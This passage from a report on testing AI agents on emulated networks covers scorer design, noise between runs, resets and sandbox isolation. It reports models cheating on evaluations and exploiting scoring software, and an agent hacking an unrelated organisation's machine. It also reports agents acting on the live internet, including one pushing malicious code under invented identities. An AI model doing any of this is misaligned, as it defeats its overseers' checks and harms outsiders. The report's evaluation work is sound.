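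Rules about good working habits have a similar weakness. Twabi and colleagues treat ten diagnostic steps in a row as one sign of a "meltdown", but a careful engineer might well run ten checks on an unfamiliar network before changing anything. In NetConfArena, the stronger DeepSeek agents spent more than half of their actions on checks. In NetAgentBench, GPT-5 had both the highest success rate and the highest meltdown rate. Llama-3.3 had the lowest meltdown rate, largely because it stopped after an average of 3.6 turns.

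Milestones are more reliable if they describe states of the network, such as "the branch router answers messages from head office", because these can be checked whatever tools the agent used. But even a milestone of this kind can favour one solution. For example, "the old route is back in the table" would penalise an agent that sensibly sent the traffic another way. An evaluator should choose milestones that every valid repair has to reach, and should give full marks to a run that fully succeeds even if it missed a milestone.

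For troubleshooting, *Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents* separates detecting a fault, finding its cause and repairing it. This division is sensible, but each stage also needs an exact pass criterion. In the paper's demonstration, the researchers made the link from switch s1 to switch s3 lose messages. In the printed log, the agent suspects traffic in the opposite direction, from s3 to s1, and the researchers counted the fault as located at s3. The agent's answer is close enough to send a technician to the right cable, but it would fail a scoring rule that required the correct direction.

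Evaluators also need to score an agent's diagnosis separately from its repair. Asadli and colleagues had three language models compare each written diagnosis with the true list of faults. The agents generally repaired more than the single-reply versions, but their diagnoses tended to score lower because they named more nonexistent faults. An operator who read only the diagnosis would therefore underrate the agent's repairs.

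Attacks on a whole network are harder to divide into stages because nobody can list every useful intermediate state in advance. For the Cochise runs, Happe and Cito distinguished compromised accounts from near misses and leads. A program can confirm that a stolen password works, but it takes someone who knows the attack to judge whether a failed attempt was one wrong setting away from success or whether a lead was worth following. Experts may disagree, so an evaluator should have two of them mark at least some of the logs and publish how often they agreed.

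### Scorers that pass failures and fail successes

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned the known mistakes of benchmark designers into a checklist. For every task, they ask whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and whether a pass from the scorer means that the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task design and seven had flaws in scoring.

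Their most striking example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. But the scorer also passed an agent that returned nothing. That agent succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

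The same thing could easily happen in a network. One fault on NetArena's list slows traffic, and another adds a route with such low priority that routers may never use it. Neither necessarily stops a test message from arriving. If the scorer only counts replies, an agent that does nothing would pass these tasks, unless the task generator discards faults with no visible effect. To prevent this, FaulT-Bench's developers check that each fault is present before the agent starts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classes a misleading score as a measurement failure even when the agent did nothing to exploit the flaw. This seems right, since the published score is wrong either way.

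Scorers also fail agents that should pass. Zhu and colleagues cite one benchmark in which unstated assumptions about the format of answers lowered scores by 5.3%, and another in which limits on how often agents could visit a website made tasks impossible. In a network, a scorer can test the connection before the routers have settled on new paths, or require the original route when a different one works equally well.

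Under the checklist, tests that compare states should include every state that counts as success, check parts of the system that the agent had no reason to touch, and use a target that a trivial change is unlikely to reach. NetConfArena only partly meets the second requirement because its tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the instruction explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass while breaking a connection elsewhere.

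These flaws can have a large effect on scores. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark still in development, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### Passes earned by shortcuts

More capable agents also find ways to pass that the designer didn't anticipate. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for this behaviour in hacking-competition tasks. It defined cheating, as quoted by CyberScoop, as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the scoring software. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although nobody had prompted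 the models to cheat. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried. The rates appear to include failed attempts, so the share of false passes may be lower.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar behaviour in its logs. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe models that crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. A scorer that checks only whether the service went down would count both as successes. Other models looked up published solutions. CAISI used a language model to search the logs and had people confirm each successful case. It warns that reading a few logs at random may miss behaviour this rare.

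The scoring software may be the easiest part of a benchmark to exploit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. SWE-bench, which tests software repair, runs its scoring checks in the same container that holds the agent's work, so a nine-line file left there was enough to make the checks report success.

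The same trick could work on network testbeds. If the scorer sends its test messages from a machine where the agent has administrator rights, the agent could replace the messaging program with one that always reports a reply. The scorer should send the messages from machines the agent cannot log in to, and evaluators should store the list of planted faults outside the testbed.

Patching individual holes is less reliable than this separation. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) cites an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which the score was still computed where the agent's code ran. The strongest attacker that could read the scorer's code succeeded in 63% of its attempts. A scorer that was adequate last year may also fail with a better agent, so *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) treats a benchmark's validity as something that needs continuing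 maintenance.

### Testing the scorer before the agent

Evaluators can catch many of these errors by running a few simple scripts through every scorer before any agent attempts the task. The two essential scripts are one that does nothing and one that applies a known-good repair. Three others are worth the small extra effort.

| Script | Expected result on a faulty network | Likely problem if the result differs |
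|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Fail | The fault is missing, or the scorer cannot see it |
| Reads some settings and stops | Fail, with no partial credit | The score rewards activity |
| Applies a known-good repair | Pass every time | The task is impossible, or the scorer is too strict or too early |
| Applies a different valid repair | Pass | The scorer recognises only one solution |
| Repairs the fault but breaks another connection | Fail | The scorer ignores side effects |

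The script that only reads settings would have been a useful baseline for *NetAgentBench*. The benchmark's overall score is the average of three parts: the share of requirements met, whether the configuration survives being applied twice, and the share of commands that are valid. A script that issues one valid read command and then stops scores 1 on the last part, so by the printed formula its overall score is at least 0.33. Three of the four models averaged between 0.22 and 0.31, lower than a script that changes nothing. Success rates avoid this problem because the script would complete no tasks.

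The known-good script should run many times, since a single pass could be luck. If it fails once in 20 runs, a perfect agent would probably fail about 5% of its runs for reasons unrelated to its ability. For every task, Liu and colleagues ran a reference configuration through the tests and revised the task until the configuration passed reliably. This check confirms that at least one solution works, but not that the scorer accepts other correct solutions.

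When the network is healthy and the complaint is false, doing nothing is correct, so a script that stops immediately may pass. Evaluators should report these tasks separately from the repair tasks and require the agent to state that it found no fault, so that an empty answer doesn't count as a diagnosis. Scripts like this need no model and take very little compute, so evaluators can rerun them whenever someone changes a task, the scorer or the testbed.

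## Why the same agent gets different results on the same network

An agent can restore a branch office's connection in one run and fail in the next, even if the task and the scorer are sound. The model may choose different commands, the network may respond differently to the same commands, or the computers that run the network may be busier. These causes also interact, because an agent that gets a different reply usually does something different next.

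### Random choices in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. If an agent has a 70% chance of starting a repair by reading the routing table and a 30% chance of starting with a test message, two runs will begin with different commands 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A setting called the temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

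*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variation that comes from the model alone by giving agents simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. Six models from 2024 and 2025 attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or arranging a meeting, ten times each at temperature 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the sequences of tools used in repeated runs averaged 0.87. The details the agents filled in, such as dates and search terms, were less similar, at 0.69.

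Agents that changed their sequence of tools from run to run failed more often. The more consistent half of the model-task combinations were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent half. Variation in the details of the tool calls had no clear effect on success, but it may matter more on a network. Searching an address book for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same person, whereas two network addresses that differ by one digit belong to different machines.

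The wording of the task also mattered. When Yagubyan deliberately made requests vague, the match in details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear requests. Vague repair tickets probably add variation too, and many real tickets are vague.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix this

In practice, runs differ even with the temperature set to 0, which should remove chance and make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding.

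Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

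Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions changes mainly because the server's batch size changes. A server normally processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its routines divide up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so an agent's next command can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times. This is not the main cause, since the calculation gives identical results if the server processes exactly the same set of requests again.

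Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

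The fix makes the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds needed 42 with the faster of two versions. Only people who control the server can use the fix, so most evaluators who use a commercial model can't. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, from November 2026, still lists batching as a reason for repeating experiments.

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same output either. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending a provider 50 byte-identical requests with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 programs were exactly right.

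### Changes to hosted models

A provider can also change the model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates and new low-level software on the provider's machines among the reasons identical requests get different answers. These changes are harder to notice than variation from sampling because they can shift all later runs in the same direction. If an evaluator tests one harness in March and another in April, they can mistake the effect of an update between the tests for a difference between the harnesses.

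That paper ran any two methods it compared on the same day and requested a fixed version of the model where the provider offered one. Alternating the two harnesses from run to run would protect the comparison further, since an update at midday would then affect both. The paper also repeated its work with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. Even with an open-weight model, the evaluator should record the hardware and software, because Thinking Machines warns that a different chip or library version can change the arithmetic.

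### Variation in the network

Even if an agent sends the same commands in two runs, the network may behave differently. One reason is a race, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. For example, some routers that learn two equally good routes keep the one that arrived first. If two neighbours announce a route to the branch office at nearly the same moment, traffic may take a different path in each run. A fault on one path will then affect only one run.

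Timers can also make results vary. Many routers use OSPF, a protocol in which neighbouring routers exchange regular hello messages and stop using each other's routes when the messages stop. Twabi and colleagues describe a series of commands that briefly silences all of a router's ports before switching one back on. If a hello message is missed during that gap, the neighbours may lose contact for a while. Whether this happens depends on timing, so the same commands can interrupt service in one run and not in another. This example seems to conflict with the paper's claim that all variation between its runs came from the models.

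Results also depend on when the agent checks the network. An agent that tests a correct repair before the routers have settled may undo it. Liu and colleagues provide a wait action that an agent can use to avoid this. The model's speed also affects the timing, so a slow reply from a busy provider can help the agent by giving the routers longer to settle.

Users and scheduled jobs cause events that the agent does not control. On GOAD, the simulated staff typically act every five minutes, so an agent that listens to traffic for two minutes from a random starting time has a 40% chance of catching one of these events. Services can also crash partway through a run, as Windows machines sometimes do when attacked with the EternalBlue exploit.

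*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) defines a static range as one that changes only in response to the agent under test, and a dynamic range as one in which other agents attack or defend on their own. Each of these other agents runs on a model whose output can vary, so a defender may block an attack in one run and overlook it in the next.

When a test network connects to the internet, changes outside it can alter an agent's results. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points to web pages that change between runs, sessions left over from earlier visits, and sites that limit how often a program may call them. Outside changes can also break tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, made partly because outside software had changed since that version was built.

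In *EnvPilot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that installs the software a programming project needs. In three runs on 112 projects at temperature 0, it succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of them, a spread of eight percentage points. They name network delays and variation in the model provider's service as possible causes. The three totals give an idea of the combined effect but don't show how much each cause contributed.

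### The computers underneath

A testbed of virtual machines or containers runs on physical computers with limited memory and processing power. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, changing only the limits and keeping the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the resources that the benchmark specified and killed it if it exceeded them, while the most generous had no cap.

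The success rate was six percentage points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Many of those failures happened when a brief peak in memory use killed a container that had no memory to spare.

The intermediate settings show two separate effects of a larger allowance. Tripling it cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the range of chance, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on course to succeed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost four, because the extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard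 packages, which used up a small container's memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

A moderate increase in resources therefore removed noise, and a larger one made the test easier. The effect also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, each attempted ten times, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this. They advise scepticism about differences of less than three points between agents unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

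Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for choosing resources. Its maintainers now treat any change in an agent's resources as a new major version and require new runs.

None of the studies discussed here ran an equivalent experiment on an emulated network, but the effect could well be larger there because many emulated routers share one computer. If that computer is short of processing power, a router may send its hello messages late, and its neighbours may then drop routes that were working. The agent would see a fault that the evaluator never planted. An evaluator who runs ten networks side by side on one server to save time should first check that one network running alone gives the same results.

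### How small differences grow

An agent's early choices affect everything it sees later. Suppose that two runs have a 1% chance at each step of making a materially different choice, and that the steps are independent. The chance that they diverge at some point in 100 steps is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each step had an independent 1% chance of making two runs diverge, the chance of divergence would be 18% over 20 steps and 95% over 300. Real steps are not independent, and runs that diverge may still reach the same result, for example if one agent checks the router first and the other checks the cable. But the calculation shows why a level of variation that hardly matters in a short task can dominate a long one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models and found that tasks with more steps also produced a larger number of distinct action sequences (a correlation of 0.51).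 The models differed greatly in how early their runs diverged. Runs with a Llama model had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of the problem. It tested three open-weight models from 2025 with two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on each of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

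The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With one harness, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the faults at temperature 0, so a single pass could have given either figure. The standard deviation at temperature 0 was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. It was above 1.5 points in three of the six combinations, and in all six it was at least as high as at the recommended temperature.

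Setting the temperature to 0 made one agent much worse. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler harness solved 31.4% of the faults at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for stability may measure a weaker agent than the one people use, without gaining any stability.

In the logs, two runs of the same agent typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a fault in Django, a package for building websites. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for a particular component. It searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second run, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

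An average over 500 tasks hides most of this variation. DeepSWE-preview with the other harness averaged 34.4%. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result would vary between attempts on about 37% of them. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a mid-range model. Over five repetitions, the model's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some repetitions and failed in others.

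A run on a whole network does not average results over 500 tasks, as the coding benchmark does. If the evaluator asks only whether the agent restored the branch office, each run gives a single yes or no, and no averaging reduces the variation between runs. Coding and network tasks also differ in other ways that make it risky to apply the figures of 2.2 to 6.0 points to networks. A network keeps changing between commands, whereas nobody else edits the files during a coding task. An agent can usually undo a bad edit, but a bad network command may cut off its own access. On the other hand, a network agent that tests its work may recover from a poor start. Tseng and colleagues' repeated runs on emulated networks are more relevant but involved only three passes.

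### Separating the causes

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that developers may not be able to tell whether an agent failed because of a real defect, an unlucky sample, a problem in the environment or some mixture of these. It compares the situation to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass and fail without any change to the program. To reproduce an agent's failure, developers have to control, replay or at least log the random parts of the run.

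The network's share is the easier one to measure, because it needs no model. The evaluator records the commands from a run, restores the network to the same starting state, and sends the same commands again with the same pauses between them. Any difference in the result must then come from the network, the computers underneath or the scorer. Repeating this with several recorded runs makes it possible to divide up the variation:

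Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | A)] + Var(E[Y | A])

Here Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and A is the sequence of commands. The first term is the variation that remains when the commands stay fixed, and the second is the variation that comes from differences between command sequences.

Suppose an evaluator records four runs and replays each one ten times. For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p).

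| Recorded run | Successful replays | Success rate | Variance within the replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. The average variance within the replays is 0.045, or 18% of the total. The other 82% comes from the agent sending different commands in different runs. With so few runs these shares are rough, but they would be a reason for the evaluator to look at the model's choices before rebuilding the testbed.

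A replay runs the agent's recorded commands without adapting to the network's replies. If a router takes longer than usual to settle, a good agent may wait and try again, while the replay continues and fails. A replay can therefore exaggerate the network's effect on a careful agent. It can also miss part of the effect, because an unusual reply from the network may have led the agent to choose the recorded commands. Some of these commands will not work a second time because they contain a process number or session key that has changed.

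*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses replays to train programming agents and applies a consistency filter based on three reruns. This filter makes sense for training, but an evaluator measuring the network's share of the variation in results has to keep the inconsistent replays, because they contain that variation.

To estimate how much of the variation comes from the model, the evaluator starts the agent repeatedly from one snapshot, a saved copy of the network's complete state. Because all the runs begin from the same state, differences in their first commands must come from the model or its provider. Later differences are harder to attribute because the network can also respond differently from run to run. If the replays almost always end the same way and the agent's runs do not, the model is probably responsible for most of the variation. A simulator with a fixed seed, or fixed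 tools like Yagubyan's, makes the model's share easier to measure, but the network is less realistic.

If a language model does the scoring, the scoring needs a separate check. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three complete repetitions of its test and, separately, three rounds of scoring on the same finished runs. For two models, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points across the complete repetitions, and 0.95 and 0.79 points across the rounds of scoring alone. Scoring was evidently a substantial source of variation, but the figures are too rough to say how substantial, since for the second model the scoring alone appears to vary more than the whole process.

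With many tasks and repetitions, evaluators can estimate at once how much of the variance comes from each source. *EVA-Bench* (2026) does this for voice agents by dividing the variance among scenarios, repeated trials and the scorer. On all nine of its measures, repeating the same scenario added more variance than moving to a different one.

### A reproducible task and a reproducible agent

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on repairing and analysing models of electricity networks in a simulator, distinguishes a reproducible task from a reproducible agent result. It calls the task reproducible if a fixed series of actions always receives the same score, which requires publishing the simulator's version and settings, the starting files and the scoring program. It calls the agent's result reproducible if repeated runs give statistically stable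 scores, even when the agent takes different actions each time.

In one task, the agent had to correct four control settings in a faulty model of a solar plant. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both succeeded in all ten of their runs, although they typically chose different values. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. In a second task, the agent had to find the most dangerous short circuits and test countermeasures. The five commercial models had success rates from 70% to 100%. Most of Haiku's failures on this task happened because it had trouble operating the simulator, not because it misjudged the grid.

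A task on a simulated power grid is fairly easy to reproduce, because the grid doesn't change while the model generates its next action. An emulated computer network runs in real time, so a fixed script can pass in, for example, only 48 of 50 replays even when the evaluator has published every file. The task is then reproducible only statistically, and the evaluator should publish the script's success rate next to the agent's.

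### Noise and ability

Some variation between runs is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If an operator plans to use an agent at temperature 1, the agent will also make random choices in real use, and an agent that succeeds in half its runs is less useful than one that always succeeds. Removing that variation would misrepresent the agent. Variation from an overloaded test server isn't relevant, because the operator will never use that server.

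Evaluators can decide how to treat variation by asking whether the same kind would occur in real use and whether a better agent could cope with it. The answers suggest the following treatment for common cases.

| Source of variation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sampling at the agent's normal temperature | Keep it and repeat the runs |
| Routes that take different times to settle | Keep it, because a good agent waits and checks again |
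| Users and scheduled jobs | Keep them, and vary the agent's starting time |
| A test server that kills containers or slows routers | Remove it |
| A scorer that marks the same final state differently | Remove it |
| An unannounced change to the model | Treat the changed model as a new agent |

Slow replies from a model provider are harder to classify. They are noise in a comparison of two models' knowledge of routing, but an operator who will depend on the same provider during an outage needs to know about them. A server crash counts as part of the result if the agent's own command caused it, but a server that also crashes when nobody touches it needs repair before the test continues.

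The evaluator must also decide what should be consistent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes consistency in outcomes, in the steps an agent takes and in the resources it uses. For a written report, an operator may care only about the outcome. The steps matter more on a live network, which is why a benchmark like NetArena scores safety separately.

Removing noise can also remove part of the test. For example, an evaluator could hold back each reply until all the routers have settled. Results would become more stable, but the test would no longer show whether the agent knows to wait.

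## Resetting the network between runs and sealing it off from real systems

Every run has to start from the same state for repeated runs to measure how much an agent's results vary. An agent that repairs a branch office's connection may also leave a spare route on a router, a new account on a server and a disk full of logs. Unless the evaluator removes all of these, the next run starts from a different state. A reset can undo changes inside the testbed but not changes to outside systems, so evaluators also have to control what the agent can reach.

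### A fresh start

An evaluator can rebuild the network from installation files and scripts, or restore a snapshot of it. Tseng and colleagues start a new emulated network for each scenario, which is practical because containers start quickly. A network of full Windows machines, such as GOAD, takes much longer to build, so a snapshot is usually more practical. Rebuild scripts also provide a record of what the network contains. But scripts that download software may install a newer version later, so the evaluator should keep local copies of every package.

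Either way, the reset can follow the same steps:

1. Copy the logs, final settings and recorded traffic to a machine outside the testbed, because the reset will erase them.
2. Shut down every machine, then rebuild or restore all of them. Snapshots must all come from the same moment, or one router may hold routes that its neighbour has already withdrawn.
3. Set every clock from one source inside the testbed, then restart the services that depend on the time.
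4. Start the simulated users and scheduled jobs, and record when they started and with which seed.
5. Replace the agent's own machine and clear the harness's notes.
6. Wait for the routers to settle. Then check that the planted fault is present and that everything else works.
7. From the agent's machine, try to reach several outside addresses and confirm that every attempt fails.
8. Start the agent.

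The agent's own machine is easy to overlook during a reset because it is not part of the network under repair or attack. It may still hold the previous run's command history, downloaded tools and stolen passwords. Some harnesses also save notes for later sessions. These notes are useful in daily work, but in a test they give the agent what it found in the previous run.

### What a snapshot misses

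Some of the data in a snapshot can expire before the snapshot is restored. Active Directory, for example, lets users prove their identity with tickets that last ten hours by default. If an evaluator restores Monday's snapshot on Thursday and corrects the clocks, every saved ticket will have expired. The simulated staff may then be unable to open shared folders until they log in again, and an agent that relies on their activity will see none. The evaluator could instead leave all the clocks on Monday's time, but they must still agree with one another, because Active Directory by default rejects logins when two clocks differ by more than five minutes. Clocks also drift apart during a long run, so the machines need a common time source.

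An agent can also learn more about earlier work from a restored machine than the evaluator intended. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. An agent that can do this might also work out what earlier agents tried.

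Leftovers can bias a score considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of runs on a clean network, but the traces of one successful run raise its chance in the next run to 80%. Over a long series, its success rate p satisfies:

p = 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 71%, so the evaluator would overstate the agent's ability by 21 percentage points. The runs would also no longer be independent, so 20 of them would provide less information about the agent than 20 clean runs. Changes left over from earlier runs can also lower a score, for example if the first agent locks an account that the second one needs.

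To test a reset, the evaluator can make harmless changes, such as adding a text file to each machine, an unused account and an extra route, then run the reset and check that they are gone. When comparing two agents, it also helps to randomise the order in which they run, so that any leftovers the check missed do not always favour the same agent.

### Virtual clocks and seeds

Even a perfect reset leaves time and chance free to vary during the run. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, put both under the evaluator's control. Their 33 tasks use imitated online services, which give the agent items such as temporary download links. The agent has to use each item before it expires and without changing a single character. An item that a service issues at time t₀ with lifetime τ is valid at time t only if:

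t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + τ

ContractBench measures time with a virtual clock, a counter that the test software advances by its own rules. With a real clock, a slow reply from the model provider could make a competent agent miss the deadline. A single seed fixes every random element, including item order, access code contents and small timing variations, so the same template and seed always produce the same task.

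The developers checked this by running a reference solution for each task under the same clock as the agents. All 33 solutions passed with each of ten seeds, or 330 times in total. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 38 models they tested, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs. Since the reference solutions all passed, its 22 failures can't be due to impossible tasks.

A virtual clock works only if every program that needs the time reads it from that clock. This is easy to arrange for small servers written for the test, but real router software reads the computer's clock and runs its own timers. If these differ from the virtual clock, routers may drop working connections. Simulators such as ns-3 avoid the problem because all their routers exist only in simulated time, but they don't reproduce the real software's quirks. A virtual clock can also hide an agent's slowness. If the clock stops while the model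 computes its next command, an agent that takes ten minutes per command looks as good as one that takes ten seconds, although the branch office would have to wait much longer.

For an emulated network, a reasonable compromise is to keep real clocks and seed only the events the evaluator schedules, such as user logins and planted faults. Every agent should be tested on the same several seeds, since a single seed might happen to suit one agent's habits. Two agents with the same seed can still see different events, because one may be listening to traffic when a user logs in while the other is restarting a router.

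### Deciding in advance which runs do not count

Some runs go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent, and it is right to exclude them. But an evaluator who decides which runs to exclude after seeing the scores will tend to look for such problems only in the runs where the agent failed.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 40 runs, and the host computer briefly stalled in eight of them, four successes and four failures. An evaluator who checks only the failures for stalls drops four runs and reports 20 of 36, or 56%. An evaluator who checks every run drops all eight and reports 16 of 32, or 50%. The evaluator can also report what the rate would be if all eight excluded runs had failed (16 of 40, or 40%) or succeeded (24 of 40, or 60%).

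Written rules, fixed before the first run, might look like this:

| Event | Decision |
|---|---|
| The health check fails before the agent starts | Reset and try again; no run has taken place |
| The host computer fails during the run | Invalid; repeat from a fresh start |
| The agent's own command crashes a server | Valid |
| A server crashes and the logs do not show why | Valid, but report such runs separately |
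| The task's instructions contain an error | Invalid for every agent that received them |
| The agent reaches a system outside the testbed | Stop the run, exclude it from the score and report it as a safety incident |

Someone who has not seen the scores should apply these rules, and the published results should include the number of invalid runs for each agent. If one agent has many more invalid runs than another, its actions may be causing what look like accidents.

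Two of these rules would apply to a run from January 2026 described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine, but it accidentally created an address conflict that made the target unreachable. It then tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work because of a mistake in the harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a machine that belonged to an unrelated organisation. The agent caused the original failure, so that part of the run is a fair result. Everything after the first attempt to abort shows what an agent does when it can't stop, which the evaluators had not set out to measure. A test of the harness should therefore include a script that tries to abort the task.

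### An open connection

That agent could do harm because its testbed had a route to the internet. Evaluators normally run an agent's commands in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Some have deliberately left the sandbox connected because real attackers and engineers use the internet. The connection makes runs harder to repeat and lets a mistake in the test affect people who never agreed to take part.

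AISI's cyber tests had internet access by default until the summer of 2026. In late July, the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The developers' misuse filters were off so that the test would measure the models' full ability. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

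AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen of them occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two in one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

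The setup included an internet connection, so the agents did not break out of the sandbox by using it. Nobody had told them not to use it against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

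The incident is also an example of a failed reset. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Restoring the range could not remove any of this, because it was on someone else's website. The 43 Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, and 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would act this way from a clean start. The 19 actions are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

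AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access controls, started monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and environments. These changes allowed it to resume most of its evaluation work. According to the August report, staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, the monitoring would be able to block actions outside the permitted scope, and extra checks would confirm that each task was solvable by the intended route. A known-good script of the kind used to test scorers would be enough to check solvability, provided that it follows the same written instructions as the agent.

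### Real systems labelled as a simulation

Unlike AISI, Anthropic did not know that its agents were online in some of its tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs for similar incidents.

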